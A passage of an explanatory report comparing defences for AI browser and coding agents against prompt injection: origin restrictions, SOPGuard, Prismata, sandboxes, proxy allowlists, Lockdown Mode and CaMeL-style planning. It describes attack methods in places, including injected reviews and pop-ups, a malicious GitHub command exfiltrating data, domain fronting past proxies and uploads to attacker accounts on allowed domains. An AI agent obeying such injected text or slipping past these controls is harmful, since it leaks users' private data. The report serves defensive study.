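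Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies to the findings, according to the paper. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared, but a later University of Washington news release lists Perplexity as also declining. Kohlbrenner says in the release that "browser agents aren't ready for the public". On the project's web page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome.

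The products were already changing during the study. Chrome's agent could not type into pages until Google released Auto Browse in late January, which made the agent more useful but also gave it the ability an attack still required. OpenAI retired Atlas in August. Tests after the study suggest that newer models alone had not solved the problem. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents handle private data on one mock site and then visit another that contained an injection. Atlas, by then running GPT-5.5, wrote the private data into the second site in 99 of 150 runs. Comet did so in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comet had refused Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple injection, so these results support their warning that a better-written one might work.

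### Limiting which sites an agent may use

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's conversation. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content the model has read. The agent could contact any site while the list is empty, and only the listed origin once there is one. It could contact no site once the list has several origins, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model's output.

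This rule would stop an agent from sending the contents of an email to a hostile site, but it would also prevent nearly all tasks that involve more than one site. An agent that had opened one restaurant's website could not open a second to compare menus. Web search returns text from many origins at once, so an agent that had searched for restaurants could not open any of the results. The rule works for tasks that stay within a single site. Trail of Bits expects it to need further research.

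Google's version is more permissive. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes "Agent Origin Sets", which limit the agent to sites relevant to its task:

1. The model that plans the task proposes a site to visit.
2. A separate gating function, which never sees untrusted web content, judges whether the site is relevant.
3. If it is, Chrome adds the site to one of two sets. The agent may only read sites in the read-only set, but may also click and type on sites in the read-writable set.
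4. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including frames from unrelated sites, such as adverts.

Parker's example is an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a shopping cart on a grocer's site. The agent can be allowed only to read the recipe site, but both to read and write on the grocer's. If injected instructions on the recipe site directed the agent to open the user's mailbox, the gating function should reject the mailbox as irrelevant. Chrome also checks addresses that the model writes and allows only known, public ones, which would block a made-up Wikipedia subdomain.

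The protection weakens when the task needs the sensitive site. An agent that must read the user's mail and then book a table has both the mailbox and the booking site in its sets, so the sets don't stop it from copying too much from one to the other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google has not explained how the gating function judges relevance or how well it resists manipulation. Almost two months after Google's announcement, they found that Chrome's agent could read frames from other sites. One possible reason is that the first version tracked only the read-writable set.

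Google has not published how many tasks the sets block. Parker says it is hard to find the right balance without seeing how users' tasks interact with the limits, and that Google will adjust the limits to reduce friction. If the gating function rejects a grocer the user wanted, the task fails, but if it accepts too many sites, the sets offer little protection.

### Asking before data crosses

SOPGuard, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, lets the agent visit and read any site but interrupts it before it writes one site's data into another. They built it into BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. It works as follows:

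1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the text with the page's origin.
2. When the model produces something new from that text, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard asks the model which earlier texts it used and passes their labels on.
3. When the agent is about to type into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels on the text with the page's origin.
4. If any label differs, the browser shows the user both origins and waits for approval.

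The second step avoids needless interruptions. If SOPGuard instead labeled everything the agent writes with every site visited so far, an agent that had once opened the user's email would need permission for almost every later form. Asking the model gives much more accurate labels. With GPT-5.4, the overlap between the model's labels and human annotators' labels was at least 0.955 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the data came from ten sites.

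However, this also makes SOPGuard's containment partly dependent on the model. An attacker can use an injection to try to convince the model that private text came from the hostile page itself, in which case SOPGuard doesn't detect that the text is moving between sites. Wang and colleagues tested such attacks and found that they raised the leak rate only slightly, but they acknowledge that stronger ones may exist.

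SOPGuard cut leaks between sites to zero in the main tests, including leaks that occurred without an attacker. Without SOPGuard, BrowserOS included private content from a frame every time a user asked it to summarise a page and type the summary into a text box. Even without SOPGuard, it did not leak when it visited the two sites one after the other with no injection present.

SOPGuard made tasks take 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant change in utility. With GPT-5.4, for example, BrowserOS scored 0.328 on the Mind2Web benchmark without SOPGuard and 0.324 with it. But these tests are weak evidence about the tasks SOPGuard was most likely to disrupt. Mind2Web tasks each stay on a single site, where SOPGuard rarely needs to interrupt. On 100 harmless tasks involving different sites, BrowserOS scored 100% with and without SOPGuard, so those tasks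 were too easy to show a modest loss. The measured overhead also excludes the time a real user would spend reading and answering each request.

Trying to detect hostile pages instead would probably reduce usefulness more. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors, and none had both a low false positive rate and a low rate of missed attacks. WebSentinel, for instance, missed at most 1% of the pages with injections but wrongly flagged between 6% and 44% of clean pages, depending on the site. SOPGuard does not have to detect hostile pages, because it checks only where data came from and where it is going.

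SOPGuard's main weakness is that many attacks never cross between sites. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message on Instagram that made an agent collect its user's contacts, which the agent could then pass on through Instagram's own chat. This attack stays on one origin, so SOPGuard would not intervene.

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested SOPGuard against their own rival defence on 28 mock websites, using five newer models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 56 harmless tasks, 22 required data to move between sites. SOPGuard needed only 0.22 approvals per completed task, but between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Real attackers would do worse, because the test let the attacker dictate the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted content. On the other hand, the simulated user never approved an unsafe request.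 These success rates therefore measure the share of attacks that SOPGuard leaves the model itself to resist, rather than the share that would succeed in practice.

An agent's choices can also reveal private facts, even if it copies no data. If an agent learns from the user's email that they have coeliac disease and then opens only the gluten-free pages of a grocer's website, the grocer can guess the diagnosis even though the agent never typed it. *AgentTell* (2026) examined this kind of leak in 9,760 sessions with six models. The sessions contained no hostile content, and the same-origin policy was intact. Neither SOPGuard's labels nor a list of permitted sites would prevent the grocer from learning the diagnosis this way, since the grocer is a legitimate part of the task.

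### Restricting parts of a page

Defending against attacks within one site requires dividing content more finely than by origin. A shop's page may contain the shop's own buttons, customers' reviews and other companies' adverts, and the agent should trust only the buttons. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that separates these parts without any help from the website. It makes new decisions for each page the agent reaches, unlike designs that fix the agent's plan in advance.

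1. A language model that sees only the user's request decides which kinds of content the task needs. The kinds are the site's own content, users' posts, marketplace sellers' listings, and outside material such as adverts.
2. For each button, link and form field, another model call judges whether the task needs it. The model sees only the request, the element and the chain of containers around it in the page's code, so a malicious review elsewhere on the page cannot influence the decision.
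3. Prismata also works inwards through each chain and labels every container before revealing what is inside. If a container is marked "Customer reviews", everything within it counts as untrusted.
4. Ordinary software then removes the content that the task doesn't need and makes the remaining untrusted content read-only. It also rejects any attempt to click or fill in a forbidden element.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a new bow tie, and a review contains an instruction to reset the user's password. The review is not part of the chain that leads to the account settings, so Prismata can disable the settings button without reading the review. Villa and colleagues checked how often this reasoning holds by examining 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on real web pages. Only 1.2% contained something the agent could click or fill in, and 0.1% did so without an earlier warning sign such as a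 heading.

Prismata assumes that the website is honest, so it protects against what strangers post there but not against a site an attacker owns. It also cannot remove reviews when the task depends on them. In the dinner example, the agent has to read reviews to choose a restaurant, so it might still see the hidden line about a new booking site. Prismata would disable any link in the review, but it checks only actions on page elements, so the agent might still go to the new site by entering its address directly.

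The table compares how the four designs would handle some common tasks. The entries follow from the designs' rules and are not test results.

| Task | Trail of Bits' proposal | Agent Origin Sets | SOPGuard | Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a laptop at three shops | Blocks it | Allows it if all three shops seem relevant | Asks before typing one shop's product name into another's search box | Allows it |
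| Move ingredients from a recipe site to a grocer's cart | Blocks it | Allows it | Asks before typing each ingredient, unless one approval covers several | Allows it if it leaves the needed buttons enabled |
| Copy a booking into a web calendar | Blocks it | Allows it if the agent may write to the calendar | Asks | Allows it |
| Read reviews and order on the same site | Allows it | Allows it, with confirmation of the purchase | Allows it | Allows it, with reviews read-only |

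### Whether Prismata is worth its cost

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated sites that include a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini in BrowserGym, a framework for testing web agents. The researchers tried to lure the agent into clicking on three kinds of pop-up, which offered a shortcut, announced that the task was complete, or told it to ignore its instructions.

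| Measure | Without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 85.5% | 0.7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks completed with no attack (benign utility) | 29.9% | 26.6% |

Prismata thus prevented almost every attack and cost 3.3 percentage points of benign utility. By the decision rule from the first section, and ignoring friction, it pays when

q × (0.855 − 0.007) × L > v × (0.299 − 0.266),

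or when qL, the chance of an attack times the loss from a successful one, exceeds about 3.9% of the task's value. For a $5 task that is about 19 cents. If a successful attack costs $2,000, Prismata pays once about one task in 10,000 meets an attack.

Prismata adds little in model fees. On a set of 20 tasks, it raised them from $1.105 to $1.623, or by about 2.6 cents per task, while reusing many earlier decisions about similar pages. The added time may matter more. Total model-request time rose to about 2.5 times what it was without Prismata, but the user's wait would grow by less because Prismata makes many of its requests simultaneously.

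The $2,000 loss is a more doubtful assumption, because Villa and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent clicked or filled in the injected content, and many of those actions would do no harm. If only one in ten led to a $2,000 loss, the average loss per successful attack would be $200, and Prismata would be worth using only if at least one task in about 1,000 encountered an attack.

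The low baseline probably hides part of the loss of usefulness. GPT-5.4-mini failed about 70% of the tasks even without Prismata, and a defence cannot lower the score on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. The drop from 29.9% to 26.6% is a loss of 11% of the agent's successes. Newer agents do much better on simulated sites. Zverev and colleagues tested five recent models that completed between 67% and 86% of harmless tasks, even with a defence in place. If Prismata also made an agent that completes 80% of tasks lose 11% of its successes, the drop would be 8.8 points instead of 3.3.

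A stronger agent would probably also resist more attacks on its own, leaving fewer for Prismata to prevent. The table applies both changes to the $5 task and $2,000 loss, and keeps the attack success rate with Prismata at 0.7%.

| Assumption | Prismata pays if at least this share of tasks meets an attack |
|---|---|
| Measured figures | 1 in 10,000 |
| Measured figures plus 2.6 cents in fees | 1 in 8,900 |
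| Agent with 80% utility and the same relative loss | 1 in 3,800 |
| The same agent, but only 10% of attacks succeed without Prismata | 1 in 420 |

The relative loss could be larger or smaller for a stronger agent, and only a test with one can settle which. Harder tasks involve more steps, and each step is another chance for Prismata to disable a button the agent needs. If a task were twice as long and the errors were independent, an 11% loss would become 21%. However, a better labelling model would make fewer mistakes. When GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model, labelled the elements on 20 pages, Prismata withheld about 17% of those an expert would have allowed. A capable agent might also find another route when one button is missing.

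The same problem is worse for tasks that span several sites. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 420 such tasks on real websites, involving an average of three sites each. In one, the agent has to choose a laptop by filtering models at one shop, checking stock at two others and watching video reviews. The best of the eight agent systems tested completed 8.0% of the tasks. A rule that blocked all movement between sites would make nearly every task impossible, but it could lower that system's measured utility by at most eight percentage points.

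## Sandboxes, domain allowlists and cached pages

SOPGuard and Prismata need software that can judge what an agent is reading or writing. A blunter approach restricts the computer the agent runs on and the servers it can contact, regardless of what any page contains. The deployer must then predict what the agent will need. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which run commands and use the web only occasionally, whereas web agents use it at almost every step.

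### What each kind of sandbox isolates

A container gives a group of programs its own files and network settings, but they still share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer. A flaw in the kernel could let them escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so an attacker who takes over everything inside it still has to break through the simulation. A remote browser runs on another computer, usually the vendor's, and shows the user only a view of its pages, so a malicious page has no direct route to the user's files, home network or existing cookies.

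In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic describes choosing different sandboxes for different products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. This keeps Claude away from the user's files, but it also means Claude can't work on them in place or keep a workspace between sessions. Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's own computer. The virtual machine can access a folder the user selects, but the user's credentials stay outside it.

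At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent out and left only its code execution inside. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Their administrators can retrieve logs afterwards but cannot watch the agent live.

None of these boundaries keeps data in if the agent can reach the open internet. The container software company Docker has an experimental sandbox that runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine. By default, the sandbox blocks private networks and the user's computer but allows the rest of the internet, according to Docker's *Network policies*. An agent in this sandbox can't attack the office file server, but it can send its project files to anyone on the internet.

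OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example of such a leak. A user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a problem reported on GitHub. The report contains a command that supposedly reproduces the problem. When Codex runs it, the command sends the note attached to the latest code change to the attacker's server, even though the agent never leaves its sandbox. A web agent in a remote browser could leak data in the same way, because its sandbox holds the user's request and everything the agent has read so far.

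### How a proxy checks a request

A deployer can limit the network without switching it off by sending all traffic through a proxy, a program that makes connections on the agent's behalf. Suppose Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs a command that downloads a package from registry.npmjs.org, a public library of JavaScript code. With the sandbox on, Anthropic's documentation describes roughly these steps:

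1. The command has no direct route to the internet. Settings in its environment point it to a proxy outside the sandbox.
2. The command asks the proxy to connect it to registry.npmjs.org.
3. The proxy looks for that name in its lists of denied and allowed domains. If the name is on neither list, the proxy refuses the connection or waits for a decision.
4. If the name is on the allowed list, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to the user's own computer, where private services may be running.
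5. Otherwise the proxy opens the connection and passes encrypted data in both directions without reading it.

Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, can't reach even an allowed server. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who had turned on internet access and an allowlist still got network errors. Another user explained that requests from Node, a common way to run JavaScript, had to use the proxy setting explicitly.

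A program can get around a proxy that checks only domain names. It gives the proxy an allowed name, then uses the encrypted connection to request a different site from the same hosting provider. This is called domain fronting. Docker's proxy decrypts traffic by default, so it can inspect more than the name. However, programs in the sandbox must then trust the proxy's certificate, and some accept only the real server's. The deployer has to exempt those programs from inspection or do without them.

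### Three coding agents' network settings

Codex's cloud version, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and Claude Code all offer an allowlist, but their defaults differ.

| | Codex cloud | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code's sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Internet off while the agent works | Firewall on, with a recommended allowlist | Sandbox off; once on, the list of allowed domains is empty |
| Ready-made options | No domains, common dependencies, or all domains | Recommended allowlist | None; users add domains as needed |
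| When the agent requests an unlisted domain | The request fails | The request fails and the user later sees a warning | The user gets a prompt, or the request fails, depending on the settings |
| What the network limit leaves out | Setup scripts | Setup steps and external tool servers | Built-in web tools and external tool servers |

Codex cloud has the strictest default. It first runs a setup script with full internet access to install what the project needs, then runs the agent offline. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex removes any secrets configured for the environment before the agent starts. Users can give the agent internet access by choosing the preset for common dependencies, which lists about 70 domains, or by allowing everything. The settings screen carries an "Elevated Risk" label.

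Users can also limit Codex to three request methods, GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally fetch information without submitting any. This blocks ordinary uploads, but an agent that can contact any domain can still leak private data by putting it in the address of a page it fetches. The limit also blocks some harmless work, such as copying a project with the tool Git, which usually involves a POST request even though the agent is only downloading.

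Copilot's cloud agent starts with a more useful allowlist. It includes the main package sources for popular programming languages, so many projects should work without changes. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to its proposed code change or to a comment, with the blocked address and the command that requested it. This suits an agent that works unattended, because the user can review the blocked request later. GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall. Organisations can set one policy for all their projects, but by default the settings are chosen separately for each project, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

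In its ordinary interactive mode, Claude Code prompts the user about unlisted domains, and the user can allow a domain for one session or permanently. With a strict allowlist, the proxy blocks the request instead, and Claude Code includes the blocked host's name in the result so that the model can identify why the request failed.

Claude Code can run commands outside its sandbox even when the sandbox is turned on. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to rerun it outside, and the user or an automatic check decides whether to allow it. If a missing component stops the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default. Administrators can turn off both fallbacks. The built-in tool for fetching web pages has separate permission rules, so a strict domain allowlist for commands doesn't stop the agent from reading other sites. Anthropic recommends running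 all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine if the deployer wants one boundary around everything.

### Allowed domains that accept uploads

An allowlist controls which servers an agent can contact, but usually not whose account on those servers receives the data. Suppose a deployer allows github.com so that an agent can download code. An attacker can open an account there, and if a prompt injection gives the agent a key to that account, the agent can upload the user's files to it. A proxy that checks only the domain will allow the upload.

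Cowork had this weakness with Anthropic's own servers, which it has to contact to work. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better seen as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain also allows every function it offers. The preset list for Codex includes github.com, gitlab.com and google.com, which offer many functions.

Narrower rules can close some of these routes. Copilot's firewall can limit an agent to one folder of a website, such as a single project on a company's package server. The sandboxes in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training AI models, go further and check the host, path and method of every request. Their policy for machine-learning tasks lets agents download models but not datasets from Hugging Face. For Cowork, Anthropic added a proxy that accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the virtual machine's session token, so an attacker's key no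 longer works.

Each of these rules takes work to write and maintain. A rule about paths breaks when a site reorganises its pages, and a rule about accounts has to match how a particular service identifies them. The proxy usually has to decrypt the traffic as well. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes having to install the proxy's certificate for the operating system and for individual programming environments, then configure common package managers to use it. An allowlist of ten broad domains is easy to maintain but leaves the agent many routes out of the sandbox. Splitting it into a hundred narrow rules removes most of those routes but creates many more chances to block something the agent needs.

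### What an allowlist rules out

Allowlists suit work that uses the same sites every time. An agent that checks three suppliers' websites each morning needs three entries and perhaps a few more for images and scripts. The dinner agent needs the sites of whichever restaurants its search turns up, and nobody can list those in advance. Asking the user to approve each new site would make the task possible, but comparing ten restaurants could mean ten or more prompts. If the deployer instead limits search to a few large review sites, the agent finds only the restaurants listed there.

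Even for coding, OpenAI says that finding the right domains may take "some trial and error". Logging can make this easier. Docker's proxy logs every blocked request, and the proxy in *Avalon-M1* has an audit mode that records the requests a policy would block but lets them through. A deployer can run typical tasks this way for a week and build a list from the results. The list will still miss domains that only later tasks need, which matters more for research than for routine work.

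In coding, the most common complaint is missing packages. Users in *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, could not get the agent to run their tests because it could not install the packages they needed. One user suggested moving the installation into the setup script, which has internet access. Another welcomed the suggestion but still got errors from one package. A deployer can also send package requests to an internal copy of the public package library, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes. This makes the agent less dependent on outside servers, but someone has to run the copy.

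Deployers sometimes overestimate how much access an agent needs. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) left its coding agents connected to the network so that they could install packages, but turned off web search and told them not to use the internet. None of the agents tried to install anything, and the paper concludes that the network should have been cut off.

Deployers also need to review their lists when the product changes. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), researchers disabled web search in Codex, but a separate search tool in Codex's collection of apps remained available. Agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs. The researchers found these attempts only by auditing their logs, and discarded five whole blocks of results because of them.

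Isolation from the user's computer also causes failures. A container on a vendor's server can't open a spreadsheet on the user's desktop unless the user uploads it. Claude Code's sandbox runs on the user's machine, but Docker doesn't work inside it, and on Linux a sandboxed command can't directly reach a test website running on the same computer. The usual remedy is to let one command run outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access.

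Running a web agent in a remote browser adds the risk that websites will block it. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for search agents, reports that a small number of sites blocked the automated browser used to collect pages that agents had cited. People had to open those pages by hand and sometimes prove that they were human. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web-agent benchmark, warns that such barriers will probably become stricter. Neither paper measures how many everyday tasks fail because of them. A browser in a data centre may be blocked more often than one at home because sites can recognise where its traffic comes from.

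### How much usefulness coding agents lose

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how ordinary corporate restrictions affect 12 coding agents. Each agent attempted 89 command-line tasks three times under each of three policies. The first policy had no restrictions, the second took away the agent's administrator rights, and the third also limited access to listed domains, made most files read-only and removed further privileges.

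Every agent did worse under the strictest policy, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and running costs rose by 16% to 167%. The table shows the agents with the smallest and largest cost increases.

| Agent | No restrictions | No administrator rights | Allowlist, read-only files and further limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex: tasks completed | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex: cost per task | $0.15 | $0.16 | $0.17 |
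| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build: tasks completed | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build: cost per task | $0.52 | $0.92 | $1.39 |

Losing administrator rights accounts for 15.3 of the 18.0 points that GPT-5.6 Luna lost. Grok 4.5 did slightly better once the remaining restrictions were added, which is probably noise. So the allowlist may have only slightly reduced the number of tasks these two agents completed, although it may have contributed to Grok's extra spending. But the agents had already lost administrator rights, so they couldn't install many packages and had less use for the internet. An allowlist might reduce completion more if it were the only restriction. Davidovich and colleagues do not attribute the effect of the last step to any single restriction.

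Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy because they required something it prohibited. That alone could lower an agent's score by up to 7.9 percentage points. The figures also slightly overstate the loss, because some automatic graders rejected valid solutions that used a different approach.

Agents that met a restriction rarely stopped early. Most ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer, which helps explain the higher costs. They had no notice of the restrictions in the test environment, so they had to infer a policy from an ordinary error message. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* instead refuses disallowed requests immediately and gives the reason. This might save agents many useless attempts, but Davidovich and colleagues did not test whether it does.

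Measuring how much limited internet access reduces an agent's usefulness would require giving the same agent the same tasks with open, allowlisted and no access. No published experiment appears to do this for coding or web agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) comes fairly close. In its experiment, agents had to reproduce a social science study with increasing amounts of information, but they had web access only when they also had the original paper and code, so the effect of web access can't be separated from the effect of those materials.

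Such an experiment would also be easy to get wrong. Open access can make an agent look more useful than it is, because the answers to many benchmarks are online. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can update software documentation, reports that in an earlier version 31% of runs had retrieved the original code change on which the task was based. It now blocks internet access. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), agents had web access while fixing software problems but used it in less than 1% of their tool calls. Blocking that access would have shown almost no loss, but it would not have shown how much a web agent loses on a task such as comparing hotels.

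### Fewer prompts, more configuration

Isolation can also make an agent more convenient. Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox where Claude Code can read files, change those in the project folder and run commands, but has no network access by default. Because the operating system enforces these limits, the agent no longer has to ask before each command. Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84%.

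By that figure, a coding session would drop from 50 prompts to 8. If each prompt takes ten seconds of a programmer's time, the sandbox saves seven minutes, worth $7 at $60 an hour. In the decision rule from the first section, this makes the friction f negative. Containment would save money even if no attack came, as long as lost work and configuration time cost less than $7 per session. Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts users saw before sandboxing or whether the agent completed fewer tasks, so we can't use the rule to decide the actual case.

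In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls the same approach "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The post introduces an automatic action check as an alternative, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasise the sandbox's drawbacks. Still, the two descriptions are compatible, because the sandbox reduces permission prompts for work inside the project folder but adds time to work that goes outside it.

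This makes the 84% figure a poor guide to web agents. A coding agent can edit and test for an hour without contacting a new site, but a web agent contacts one every few steps. For a web agent, a sandbox with an empty allowlist would therefore replace prompts about commands with prompts about domains.

### Lockdown Mode and cached pages

A cache of web pages avoids this problem because an agent can read many sites without contacting any of them. OpenAI uses one in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. Normally, an injection can make ChatGPT leak data by requesting a page on the attacker's server with the data in its address. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT looks for the page in OpenAI's cache instead. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that no live browsing request leaves the company's network, so the attacker's server receives nothing,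 even if the page isn't in the cache.

The same reasoning leads OpenAI to limit every other feature that could send a request to an outside server. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the changes:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Deep research, which writes long reports from many sources | Off |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch them from the web and may not show them in answers; uploads and image generation still work |
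| Files | ChatGPT can't download them for analysis; uploads still work |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections; finance and shopping features off |
| Apps in workspaces that an organisation manages | Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow |

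With agent mode off, ChatGPT is no longer a web agent and, by design, cannot do any task that requires acting on a live site. It could suggest Thai restaurants from stored reviews, but it could not check for a free table on Thursday or book one. OpenAI has published no figure for the tasks that users lose.

Of the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, Lockdown Mode restricts external communication but leaves the private data and the untrusted content in place. A malicious instruction in a cached page or an uploaded file can therefore still change an answer, for example by making ChatGPT recommend a fraudulent booking site. The user might then give their data to the site themselves.

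Apps can also let private data leak despite Lockdown Mode. If an administrator lets ChatGPT edit shared documents, an attacker could use an injection to make it copy private data into one that an outsider can read. OpenAI therefore advises administrators not to allow changes through an app, even a trusted one, unless they know who can see the result. It considers reading from trusted apps less risky, but notes that they can still supply the data an attacker wants. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change ChatGPT's memory or network access in Codex. OpenAI does not rule out leaks through new techniques or unforeseen combinations of features.

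Users with personal accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat, which lets them protect a conversation about a contract and still use the agent to book dinner in another. The protection therefore depends on their judgement when a task fails. In a managed workspace, an administrator assigns the mode to a role, and a member can't avoid it by holding a second role with more permissions.

Cached pages also make some answers worse. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* explains that a page may be missing or out of date because the site blocks crawlers, requires a login or relies heavily on scripts, or because the page is new or rarely visited. If the user asks for a specific page that is missing, ChatGPT may say it can't open it, and the user can upload the text instead. A missing page is harder to notice in a comparison. If one of four shops blocks crawlers, ChatGPT may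 recommend the cheapest of the other three without any sign that the list is incomplete.

A stale page is even worse because the answer looks normal. The restaurant's stored page may show last month's opening hours, and ChatGPT may not be able to tell the user when OpenAI saved it. OpenAI recommends cached search for general research on stable subjects but advises against it for current information or proving what a page said at a particular time.

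*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how quickly answers go out of date. The benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip, and checks an agent's claims against the live pages it cites. When the researchers rescored one unchanged set of answers, the average fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and to 61.42% after 30, a loss of about 11% of the original score. An agent that worked only from 30-day-old pages might lose a similar amount, much more of it on tasks about prices and availability than on tasks about history.

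The comparison is loose, because OpenAI refreshes some pages quickly and doesn't guarantee a schedule for the rest. Ordinary search can also return outdated information. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) measured how far the answers of several AI search services lagged behind the current values at eight public web addresses. For most services, the typical lag did not depend on the site's instructions about how long to keep a copy.

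OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode and intends it for people such as executives and security teams, which fits the decision rule. In the invented example from the first section, a measure that made both the task and the attack impossible was worthwhile only if a successful attack would cost more than about $160,000. Few attacks on personal accounts would cost that much, but an attack on an executive's mailbox might.

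Cached search on its own reduces usefulness much less. Programmers mostly look up documentation, which changes slowly, and OpenAI treats cached search as an ordinary precaution for coding. Codex uses it by default, and OpenAI (2026) allows its own staff only cached web search in Codex. By contrast, when developers add the search tool to agents they build with OpenAI's Agents API, it uses live search by default. They can choose cached search instead, or restrict live search to up to 100 domains.

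## Designs that keep web content from steering the agent

Using a cached page keeps an agent from contacting an attacker's server, but the model still reads everything on the page, including any hidden instructions. Other designs are built on the assumption that any model that reads a hostile page may obey it, so they don't let that model choose the agent's next action.

Some of these designs fix the agent's plan before it opens any page. Text from a page can then fill a blank in the plan, such as a price or a phone number, but it can't add a step. Other designs have one model read the pages and pass only restricted kinds of data, such as a number or a choice from a list, to a second model that decides what to do. In the dinner example, a malicious review could still affect which restaurant the agent picks, but it couldn't make the agent paste the calendar into a form. With a fixed plan,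 there is no such step, and with two models, the one that decides receives only a score out of ten, which can't contain an instruction.

### CaMeL and its successors

Much of this work goes back to CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. CaMeL builds on a pattern Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model chooses actions and a quarantined model reads untrusted text. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. An interpreter then runs the program, keeps outside text in variables, and checks actions against security policies. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the program reads the bill and sends one payment, and text in the bill cannot add a second. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that an injection could still raise the amount of the first payment if the policy is too loose.

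CaMeL sacrificed much of the agent's usefulness for security. Its published results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o show no successful attacks and a benign utility of 53.6%. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) measured a benign utility of 83.0% for an undefended agent with the same model, but 57.7% of attacks on it succeeded. They also found that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens.

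CaMeL requires knowing in advance what each tool does. That is feasible for an agent with twenty documented tools, but a web agent acts mostly through clicks and keystrokes, whose effects depend on pages it hasn't seen yet. Later systems have applied the idea to websites, let some information flow back to the privileged model, or adjusted the agent's permissions during the task.

### Baya writes a program before it opens the website

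*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, a web agent that follows CaMeL's approach. Suppose a user asks Baya to add the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to the cart.

1. Before any user arrives, people prepare the website. They write a catalogue of its operations, such as searching for products or adding one to a cart, with the inputs, results, side effects and possible errors of each. Where the site offers no programming interface (API) for an operation, they write code that clicks through the pages instead.
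2. A coding model receives the user's request and looks up the operations it needs. It works in a sandbox without network access, credentials or any view of the live site.
3. The model writes a Python program that searches for headphones, drops those over $200, sorts the rest by rating and adds the first to the cart. It tests the program on simulated responses.
4. A separate engine, which holds the credentials, runs the program on the real website.
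5. If the program fails, the coding model receives an error message without any content from the site. It can revise the program up to three times.

Some tasks require a judgement about free text, such as finding reviewers who complain that the ear cups are too small. The program can send the reviews to another model, which has no tools and only returns a value. In the tests, only 11 of 627 programs called such a model.

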